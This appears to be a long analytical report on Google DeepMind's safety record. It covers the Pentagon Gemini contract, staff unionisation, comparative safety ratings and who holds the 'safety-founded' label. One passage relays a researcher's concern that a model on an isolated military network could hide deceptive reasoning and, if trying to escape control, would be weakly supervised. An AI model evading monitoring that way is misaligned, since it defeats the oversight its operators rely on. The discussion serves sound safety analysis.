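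Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It left on 11 February, after its application had succeeded but before the April letter, so the letter cannot have been the reason. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) found that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Later stages of the contest involved sharing information about targets and controlling drones from "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's copy of the full story, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

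Google's ethics review evidently stopped, or at least helped stop, a project whose purpose was plain from the start. Under the April agreement, the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it will use Gemini for, so reviewers have nothing comparable to examine. An officer could ask Gemini for help with the sort of task that Google declined to build a product for, without an ethics review.

### The union drive

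Staff in London sought more permanent leverage through union recognition. The effort began after Google changed the AI Principles in February 2025 and became public in May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its DeepMind members who voted had backed the bid, but it did not publish how many voted, and there had been no vote of all staff. The workers wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore the old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

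Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. A union official told WIRED that management had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not.

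A ballot would cover about 1,000 people by WIRED's count, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200. In early December, staff were still expecting the vote, and outsiders could not tell how many of them supported it.

Even a clear victory might not give the union a say over the military contracts. Google argues that it would have to bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday. It is probably right, since British law limits compulsory bargaining to those subjects when a union wins recognition through the committee, though Google could agree to discuss more. The demand for a right to refuse particular work has better prospects than the demand to cancel contracts, because it concerns employees' own duties. That right would let employees turn down work they object to on moral grounds, but Google could give the work to somebody else.

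The union would still have some informal power. Steinhorn reports that attrition is a major concern for the lab and that the lab has not laid anyone off in years. If a few hundred Gemini researchers stopped work, Google would notice quickly. As of December, its employees had not stopped work.

They have had more success in winning the freedom to criticise Google, a much smaller concession for the company than leaving the Pentagon deal would have been. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over the military contracts and spoke to the BBC despite the lifelong non-disparagement clause in her contract. Within weeks, Google promised not to enforce the clause against former staff, and Steinhorn says it is now considering amending existing contracts as well.

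### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's acceptance

Anthropic also worked for the Pentagon, under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop these limits or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies. Anthropic refused. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and initially claimed they had to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, even for unrelated work.

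Anthropic challenged the label in court, and a federal judge called it "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, Tom's Hardware reported. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Anthropic had lost Pentagon business and spent months not knowing how many other customers it would lose. But it survived, and by the autumn Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic's models.

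Anthropic was willing to do some military work. While it was arguing with the Pentagon, it applied for the drone-swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic judged that its proposal did not cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon did not select the proposal. In February, Google was therefore more cautious than Anthropic about building technology for drones. But in April, Google accepted a contract without the binding limits that Anthropic had insisted on at great risk to itself.

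OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the agreement protected the same red lines, though some analysts found large loopholes in the wording. Turner considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI had kept some restrictions on domestic surveillance. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* calls the language of the two deals similar. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement without the full contracts. Elon Musk's xAI apparently accepted the Pentagon's terms without restrictions.

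Because these companies had signed, the Pentagon still had AI suppliers after Anthropic refused, and it would still have had them if Google had also refused. Turner thinks an earlier show of independence might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon would have found it harder to punish three of the leading developers than one. But each would have had to trust the others not to sign first, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's refusal becoming final.

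### Military ethics and AGI risk

DeepMind's founders worried about both military use and AGI, but these are separate concerns. Someone can want democracies to have autonomous weapons and still think that AGI might kill everyone, or find the extinction argument far-fetched and still refuse to help an army choose targets. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) emphasises that Liguori resigned over what Google was already doing, not over an AI that might one day turn against humanity.

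Google went from a reported ban on any military use of DeepMind's technology to a contract that lets the Pentagon decide almost everything, and the remaining limits are largely statements of intent. Staff at most slowed this change. Hassabis was better placed to ask for binding limits, but he may not have wanted any, given how he defended the new Principles.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether Google will keep its promises on AGI safety. Google had customers to please and a government to fear when it dropped its limits on military work, but an AI that escaped human control would threaten Google along with everyone else. That gives the company a selfish reason to keep some safety promises, which it lacked for this one. Still, Google can rewrite the Frontier Safety Framework too, and it rewrote the Principles after they had become inconvenient. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who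 resigned from the lab in October, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military uses and for developing superintelligence safely in the future, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Turner also sees a direct danger in running a model on an isolated military network, where Google's staff could not monitor its written reasoning for signs of deception. He expects that by default nobody else with the right training would do so. A model trying to escape control would then be weakly supervised and have access to powerful people and systems. Turner is guessing about how the Pentagon runs Gemini, and he accepts that the military could develop the necessary expertise with help from the government's AI testing centre. In its April statements to reporters, Google discussed weapons and surveillance but not who would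 monitor the model.

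## How Google DeepMind compares with other developers

Other developers have also loosened promises and rushed products, so it is hard to judge Google DeepMind's record by itself. If the founders' concern about safety still affects how the lab works, it should at least be more careful than companies whose founders had no such concern. Outside raters mostly find that it is, but Meta does about as well or better on some measures.

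### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The Institute, the non-profit behind the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered and xAI did not. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave letter grades in the categories they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades for each category and then averaged the six categories. An A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

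| Category | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C | B- | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B- | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.01 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

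The Institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, and it did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

Google DeepMind came third. Its best grade was for information sharing, although Anthropic publishes two things that Google does not: the standing instructions its chatbot follows and a detailed description of how it wants its model to behave.

Google DeepMind got its worst grade for existential safety, its founders' original subject. Every company did badly in this category. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, but ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. That finding seems harsh on Google DeepMind, which had published a long technical plan the year before, though the plan didn't commit Google to finishing the research first.

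The Institute describes Google DeepMind's structure only as a for-profit company that is part of Google. Its entry for Anthropic describes a trust that can gain the power to choose most of the company's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The reviewers also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

The Institute scored whistleblowing policies separately, out of 10. Google got 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7 and ahead of OpenAI (5.4), Meta (4.7) and xAI (1.0). Google got 9 out of 10 for stating that non-disparagement and similar agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns. The reviewers thought its record fell short of the policy, and cited complaints of retaliation and dissent over military contracts. Despite the high mark, the policy does not give staff the wider freedom to criticise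 Google that they later petitioned for.

Google DeepMind told the Institute that it pays its outside testers regardless of what they conclude. It let them use Gemini 3.1 Pro with the relevant filters off. OpenAI went further and gave testers a version of its model without refusal training, which makes it easier to find out what the model can do. Google publishes its own summary of the results, while OpenAI lets some testers publish their own findings.

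The grades are for Google DeepMind, but much of the evidence concerns Google, so they reflect a mixture of how careful the lab is and how careful Google is. The evidence includes a complaint by a sales employee in Google's British business (a tribunal dismissed her claims), lawsuits over the chatbots of Character.AI, a separate company, and lobbying by trade groups Google belongs to. One of these groups opposed an Illinois bill on frontier AI that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. The reviewers contrasted this lobbying with what Hassabis says about risk.

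Google DeepMind's score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index has risen since the first edition in 2024, when it was 1.55, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it 1.76 in July 2025, and the Institute gave it 2.08 in December. The latest fall, of 0.07, means little because the Institute had added two indicators and a reviewer. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

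The grade for safety frameworks changed more, rising from D+ to C+ in the second half of 2025, after Google released version 3.0 of its Framework. It then fell to C, even though version 3.1 strengthened most of the text. One reviewer thought Google had in effect voided earlier versions' commitments to pause. The reviewers said much the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. It gives companies credit for endorsing its own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and even a very careful company could disagree with that call. But the endorsement is one of ten indicators in one of six categories, so with equal weights it would account for under 2% of the score. A bigger limitation is that the Institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and cannot check whether it is true.

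### Ratings that rank the companies differently

SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, grades AI companies only on what they have written. For its July 2025 ratings, it scored their safety frameworks against 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company got 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention and 100% for exemplary measures. Overall, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's founder said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments.

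The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives a breakdown of one part of such an assessment:

- Google DeepMind got 16% for governance, against 48% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI, 23% for xAI and 15% for Meta.
- On decision-making alone it got 13%, the lowest of the five. It earned half marks for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but nothing for naming who is responsible for each risk, having a risk committee of managers, or setting out how to escalate an incident.

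Google has since added a short section on governance to the Framework, so its score on escalation might now be higher.

These results are more consistent with the AI Safety Index than they first appear. Google DeepMind leads Meta on the Index by 1.4 points in information sharing and 1.3 in current harms, but by only 0.3 in safety frameworks and 0.4 in governance. Google is much better than Meta at testing its models and reporting on them, but only slightly better at setting rules that constrain its own conduct. If the founders' influence survives at Google, it seems to be stronger in the company's research than in those rules.

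Microsoft appears in fewer ratings, but Stein-Perlman (2025) included it in AI Lab Watch, a tracker he ran that scored seven companies. DeepMind got the highest score for planning for dangerous AI, at 26%. Anthropic got 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, DeepMind got 13%, well behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (32%) and xAI (28%), while Microsoft and Meta got 0%. These scores are one person's judgements, and he last updated the tracker in September 2025.

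Microsoft and Amazon look better on the voluntary pledges that companies made at the White House in 2023. Academics who scored how well companies had kept those pledges gave Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI at least 60% each, with OpenAI highest at 83%. Because so many companies mostly kept the pledges, the scores do not distinguish them well.

Some newer raters test models instead of grading companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards against misuse were far weaker than those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. These tests do not depend on what a company chooses to disclose, which is a big advantage. But they measure a finished product,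 so they cannot show whether its developer would have held back a dangerous one.

### What the companies promise

Many companies that were not founded to focus on safety have now published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve safety policies and looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection for model weights and conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's policy had all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Amazon's lacked only a condition for halting development. xAI's lacked that condition, a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing.

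A company's policy can include an element and still promise very little. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Meta's policy at the time said the company would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. In version 3.0 of the Framework, which METR used, Google instead listed conditions under which it would treat a dangerous model as acceptable, so readers had to infer that Google would stop if a model did not meet them.

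Microsoft, a software company founded in 1975, had therefore made a clearer promise than Google DeepMind. The promise was also easier for Microsoft to make, because it still relied largely on OpenAI's most advanced models and was less likely to have to halt one of its own. But the lab's founding doesn't easily explain Google's wording, since founders who feared AGI would presumably have wanted the clearer version.

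Google's policy, like those of other developers, safety-founded or not, also lets the company take its competitors into account. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Google DeepMind's range of risks is more distinctive, as it was the only one of the twelve developers to cover both harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Amazon covered those plus automated AI research and nuclear and radiological weapons. Misalignment is close to what Legg warned about in 2009, so its place in the Framework may well reflect his influence. But xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, also listed loss of control, and Google had not yet attached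 any release conditions to misalignment.

### Security staff, brand and advertising

Google DeepMind may score above Meta and xAI for reasons other than its founders' concern. One could be that Google already employed many security engineers, who make safety promises easier to keep. But Microsoft also has a large security staff, and Stein-Perlman's very low scores for it suggest that such a staff does not by itself lead a company to plan for dangerous AI. Google's security staff probably did little for its grade in the AI Safety Index either, since companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights and the Institute does not try to grade their spending on it. At most, the staff may explain why Google could promise strong protection for its weights, but 11 of the 12 policies that METR compared include some commitment to protect weights.

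Google also had a famous brand to protect. Comparing DeepMind with Google Brain before their 2023 merger helps separate the effect of that brand from the effect of DeepMind's founding, because Google Brain shared Google's reputation but not DeepMind's founders. Both groups' chatbots were held back, LaMDA by Google, in part for fear of damage to its reputation, and Sparrow by DeepMind. A developer evidently did not need to be founded with a focus on safety to hold back a chatbot that made things up.

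Brain and DeepMind differed more in long-term safety research. Some people at Brain worried about safety, including Dario Amodei, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, while working there. He left the same year and later co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind kept building a team to work on the risks of AGI, with Legg's backing. A company protecting its brand has little reason to study dangers that most of its customers have never heard of, so this difference is some evidence that DeepMind's founders mattered.

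Steady advertising income might also help, because it lets a company wait, but Meta and Anthropic fit this explanation poorly. Meta also relies on advertising, and it got an F for existential safety. Anthropic, which has to sell access to its models to survive, got the highest score. Google's own history fits no better, because it relied on advertising both when it held LaMDA back and when it rushed out Bard.

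### Legal duties

Google publishes more than it used to partly because of the law. Its framework grade rose in the months when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply and California passed SB 53. METR's comparison matches parts of the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 to elements that companies had already adopted voluntarily. A company that wants to comply now has to write most of those elements down.

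But the same laws apply to Meta and xAI, which score much lower. Legal duties can raise the minimum for all the companies, but they don't explain the differences in their scores. They also don't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three frontier developers to publish such policies, since no law required one at the time. All three had founders who worried about AI risk, which is probably the best evidence in this comparison that a lab's founding matters.

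Even so, it is weaker for Google DeepMind than for the other two. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. Google published the first version of its Framework in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write one. Google may have acted out of conviction, or it may have wanted to publish a framework before the summit.

### The people the lab hired

Google DeepMind may do well because it employs many researchers who care about safety, but its founding helped to bring them in. Legg talked to applicants about AGI risk, and people who shared his concern had few other places to work on it in DeepMind's early years. If the founders' concern works through hiring, the staff and the founding are largely the same explanation.

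A company can hire such people later, or its founder can be worried and not hire them. Meta seems to have hired them later. It appointed new AI leaders in 2025, and its score then rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the December and July editions of the Index. The reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take severe risks more seriously. Since Meta's founding had not changed, the new leaders may explain the improvement, though new laws may also have helped.

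xAI is the opposite case. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and xAI became a benefit corporation soon after its creation in 2023. It gave up that status in May 2024. By 2026 the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and its score had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 in about seven months. A founder's fear of AI is evidently not enough if nobody turns it into a team with work to do.

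Comparing Google DeepMind before and after each reorganisation would be a better test, because its founding stays the same while its management changes. However, no comparable scores exist for DeepMind as a separate company or for Google Brain. The AI Safety Index began in 2024, ten years after the sale and more than a year after the merger with Brain. An earlier scoring of company policies by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%, also came after the merger, though before Google had published its Framework.

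The Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, two months before Hassabis gave up running the lab and three before the responsibility team moved to global affairs. If Google's grades for testing models fall in the next editions, that would suggest the old arrangement had been protecting the work. But nobody will be able to say with confidence what caused any change in the grades, because the two moves came within weeks of each other, several safety researchers have also left, and Google has released a new flagship model with a much longer safety report.

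### How little nine companies can prove

At first, the ranking looks like good evidence that a company's founding mission affects its grade. Of the nine companies the Institute graded, the three whose founders worried about AI risk (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) took the top three places. If founding mission made no difference and every order were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 84.

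But four of the other six companies are Chinese or French and work under different rules. Among the remaining five developers, the same three would take the top places by chance one time in ten. The result also depends on how one classifies xAI. If Musk's warnings make it safety-founded, then Meta is the only one of the five that is not, and Meta would finish outside the top three by chance four times in ten, so the result would mean almost nothing.

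Even one in ten is too generous, because the three leaders are not independent cases. OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. The three have hired from one another and borrowed one another's ideas, including the idea of a safety framework. They also build some of the most capable models, so they have more dangerous abilities to test for and more results to publish, which a rater could mistake for a difference in values.

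Adding more ratings does not solve this, because they cover mostly the same companies and share evidence. For example, the Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and draws on Stein-Perlman's list of safety research. The comparisons make some explanations less likely, especially advertising income, which Meta and Google share. They cannot show how Google DeepMind would have scored if Google had bought an equally talented lab whose founders had never worried about AGI.

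## Whether the safety label belongs to the lab or to Alphabet

Organizations that rate AI developers do not agree on whom to name as the developer of Gemini. The Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind, while the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores Google. Someone who knows DeepMind's history may expect more from Google DeepMind than from Google.

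Strictly, whether a developer is safety-founded depends only on its origin. Alphabet doesn't qualify, since Larry Page and Sergey Brin started Google to make a search engine. But people mostly use the label to predict how a developer will behave, and for that they also need to know who controls its decisions, who signed its promises, and what it does when safety conflicts with its other goals.

### Origin

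A company cannot fake its origin afterwards. Legg published his warnings before DeepMind existed, when he had nothing to sell. The origin test also uses evidence from before the behaviour it is meant to predict. If raters instead called developers safety-founded because they behaved well, it would be circular to conclude that safety-founded developers behave well.

The test's weakness is that it ignores everything that happens after a lab is founded. DeepMind passes both before and after Google bought it, although its founders lost their votes in the sale. xAI also passes if Elon Musk's old warnings about AI count, despite its very low safety scores.

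Mergers also make the label hard to assign. Google formed Google DeepMind from Google Brain and DeepMind, and only DeepMind had founders known for worrying about AGI. If a merged unit could inherit the label from either group, any company could get it by buying a small lab that had it. If both groups had to qualify, DeepMind's origin would have stopped counting in April 2023, even though Hassabis ran the new unit and Legg still worked there. It seems fairest to say that Google DeepMind inherited the origin in part, because two of DeepMind's founders and their safety team joined the new unit. Google as a whole did not inherit it, because DeepMind's founders never ran Google.

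### Control

A founder's worry changes nothing unless somebody with authority acts on it. The control test therefore identifies who can approve or stop a release, a contract or a budget, and so whom critics have to persuade. It does not predict how those people will use their control, since an independent lab can be reckless and an owner can make a reckless lab slow down.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it gained control of the lab's budget and almost everything else. The reported exception was AGI, which a contract placed under the control of an ethics board that seems to have met once.

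Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which the lab wrote for the British government six months after the merger, describes a more elaborate arrangement. A specialist team and the people building a proposed model assessed its risks together. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders, could then only recommend whether to go ahead and on what conditions. Google's own Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives, dealt with new and high-risk issues. Google's AI Principles determined which projects the lab could take on, so although one of DeepMind's founders ran the lab, he worked under Google's rules.

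Since August 2026, the safety label has belonged to the lab for some decisions and to Alphabet for others. A forum inside the lab approves model releases, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, has the final say on the lab's major decisions. Google, not the lab, made the Pentagon deal. The lab has had no outside customers, so it depends on Google for money. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and undergo an independent audit. A risk officer who reported to Kavukcuoglu would add expertise but no independence, so the audit would probably do more good.

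### Commitment

A public signature gives critics someone to hold to account, but signing is easy. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, including xAI, whose safety scores have since fallen sharply. The organisation that signs also may not be the one that makes the decisions.

| Promise or document | Named party | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons | Google DeepMind, with its three founders and Google's Jeff Dean as individuals | None |
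| 2024 Seoul commitments | Google in the official text, "Google / Google DeepMind" in a British press release | None |
| EU code of practice | Google | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| EU summary of Gemini 3 Pro's training data | Google Ireland Limited | AI Act |
| Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Google | SB 53 requires a document of this kind |

Alphabet, which owns all of these organisations, is not a named party to any of them.

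Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, announced the weapons pledge for its organisers. Conn named Google DeepMind among the organisations that had signed, five years before the merged unit took that name, but did not name Google separately. The Next Web (2018) and Australian Defence Magazine reported that the founders and Dean signed as individuals. Anca Dragan also signed as an individual, years before she led safety work at the lab.

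This was a promise by a lab that did not sell to armies, and it left out the parent company that did.

Sources differ on how they name the signatory of the 2024 Seoul commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists "Google". The UK government's press release from the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists "Google / Google DeepMind" and quotes Tom Lue, then the lab's general counsel. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) names Google DeepMind as the signatory in its scoring of the commitments.

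Whether Google or Google DeepMind signed could matter, because signatories agreed to give trusted parties, including their "home governments" where appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. The official text defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, which is the United States for Google and would be Britain for Google DeepMind. British lawmakers who complained in 2025 about how Google had handled Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had a better claim to information if Google DeepMind had signed than if only Google had.

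The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind published in April 2026 is looser, because it lets Google keep developing a model past a critical level if Google considers the model's security adequate. Google could reply that a well-guarded model still in development does not exceed any threshold. That reply is reasonable for the risk that criminals misuse the model, but much weaker for the risk that the model itself works against its developers.

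The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. A lab could therefore do all the research on a model without being its provider. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google as a signatory. Meta is not on the list, but Amazon and Microsoft are, so signing does not distinguish safety-founded developers from others.

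Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examine this duty in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the provider of the Gemini 3 Pro family as Google Ireland Limited, in Dublin. Researchers in London and California did much of the work on Gemini, but a European regulator with questions would write to Dublin. This arrangement is normal for a multinational company, and it gives the regulator a company within its jurisdiction. Who founded the lab has little bearing on which company the law treats as the provider.

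*California SB 53* (2025) places its duties on the "frontier developer", the person or company that trained or began to train a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply if the developer "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts towards the threshold, so Google could not avoid the stricter duties by having a small subsidiary do the training. But the duties still fall on the company that did the training, not on Alphabet as its owner.

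If several Google companies helped train Gemini, more than one might qualify as its developer. Google seems to use the Framework to meet SB 53's requirement. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so outsiders cannot check which Google company submits them.

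*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, notes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". Google had already called it "our" framework in its April 2025 report to the OECD, and Google DeepMind still does so on its website. The new wording makes the promise stronger in one way, because Google, unlike the lab, can bind its cloud and product divisions. But it also leaves the lab without a separate promise that would survive if Google changed its mind.

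In its 2023 response to the British government, Google DeepMind quoted Google's AI Principles, including the bans on weapons and surveillance, and pledged to uphold them. Fifteen months later Google removed both bans, so the lab's pledge to the government no longer covered weapons or surveillance.

### Conduct

What a developer does when safety requires giving something up matters more than who founded it or what it signed. Such moments are rare, and outsiders seldom learn why a company acted as it did. A developer may also behave well only because the law requires it.

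SB 53 makes this last problem worse for anyone judging Google's values, though it is good for the public. A large developer must now publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a free public release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would hardly qualify, whatever Google called it. If Google released a similar model today and published its safety report three weeks late, it would probably be breaking the law. Publishing on time is therefore weaker evidence of Google's priorities than it would have been in 2025.

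Military work is more revealing because SB 53 barely regulates it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The limits in a Pentagon contract therefore depend largely on what the developer insists on, and Google accepted use for "any lawful government purpose" without a veto.

A lab would give up more by pausing development than by taking any other precaution. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they could support a slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that their support depended on several well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the leaders promised to stop first. Hassabis spoke as Google DeepMind's chief executive, a job he gave up in August, and nothing obliges Kavukcuoglu to share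 his view.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. So the safety-founded developers retreated from their most demanding promise just as Meta did, though Meta was not founded out of concern about AI risk. They might answer that if one company paused alone, a less careful one would take the lead. That may well be true, but it was just as true when they made the pledges.

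### The tests at three dates

| Test | DeepMind in 2014 | Google DeepMind in 2023 | Google DeepMind after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passes, mainly because of Legg | Passes in part, since Google Brain had a different origin | Same as in 2023 |
| Control | Mostly fails: Google held the budget, though a board reportedly had rights over AGI | Passes in part: a founder ran the lab under Google's rules | Fails: no founder runs the lab, and its head reports to Pichai |
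| Commitment | Passes in part: both sides reportedly signed a contract, but never published it | Mostly fails: the lab relied on Google's Principles | Fails: the main promises are Google's |
| Conduct | Passes, on little evidence | Mixed | Mixed, on four months of evidence |

The 2014 result for conduct is based on the sale. The founders stood to become rich from it, but they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use, and either condition could have lowered the price or ended the talks. The lab had kept its chatbot Sparrow from the public, but in 2023 Hassabis agreed to lead Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI. Since August 2026, Google has briefly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and disclosed an embarrassing training error, but it has moved its misuse testers into its lobbying division.

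Readers could reasonably change a few of these entries. Someone who believes the 2014 agreement was as strong as Hodson's source claimed would rate DeepMind higher on control for that year. Someone who thinks Hassabis had little to do with Gemini after 2023 would lower the marks in the second column.

By the same tests, Alphabet fails on origin and has ultimate control at every date. The safety label therefore fits the lab mainly as a description of its history, and it doesn't fit Alphabet at all. Yet a worried government, employee or customer would need to influence Alphabet and Google.

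### Investors without control

Few people would call Google safety-founded for owning DeepMind and investing in Anthropic, or Microsoft for investing in OpenAI, so owning a safety-founded lab does not seem to make the owner safety-founded. The two investments are still useful comparisons because they gave the investor much less power than Google has over DeepMind.

By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company. When that board dismissed Sam Altman in November, Microsoft learned of it almost as late as the public did. It could not vote to reverse the decision, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his staff, which made their threat to leave credible and helped to bring him back. Google would not have needed such a threat at DeepMind, because it can appoint and remove the lab's head directly.

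OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause much like the one DeepMind's founders reportedly negotiated. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. In October 2025 the two companies changed these terms. An independent panel would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI is reached. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in the restructured OpenAI.

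OpenAI had a stronger bargaining position than DeepMind because Microsoft did not own it and could not impose new terms. But OpenAI needed money and computing power, so it gave up part of the clause to get a deal.

Google has even less formal power over Anthropic. Legal documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats. Google also sells Anthropic computing power, which might give it influence it lacks as a shareholder.

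The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on how much influence Google had over Anthropic. Anthropic turned down terms much like the ones Google accepted two months later, so Google either did not try to get Anthropic to accept them or tried and failed. Google made the decision for DeepMind. A safety-founded lab can therefore take a large investment and still refuse to do what the investor does, provided the investor has no voting rights.

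### Alternatives to yes or no

The safety label could expire, and for DeepMind there are three plausible dates: the sale in January 2014, the merger in April 2023, and Hassabis's departure from the top job in August 2026. Critics would choose the first and Google would presumably choose none, so raters would have to agree on a rule in advance. One sensible rule is that the label lapses when the founders can no longer refuse an owner's order. That would put the expiry in 2014, unless the ethics board really had the power that Hodson described. But a label that expired in 2014 would be almost useless for comparing scores, because the first AI Safety Index came out ten years later.

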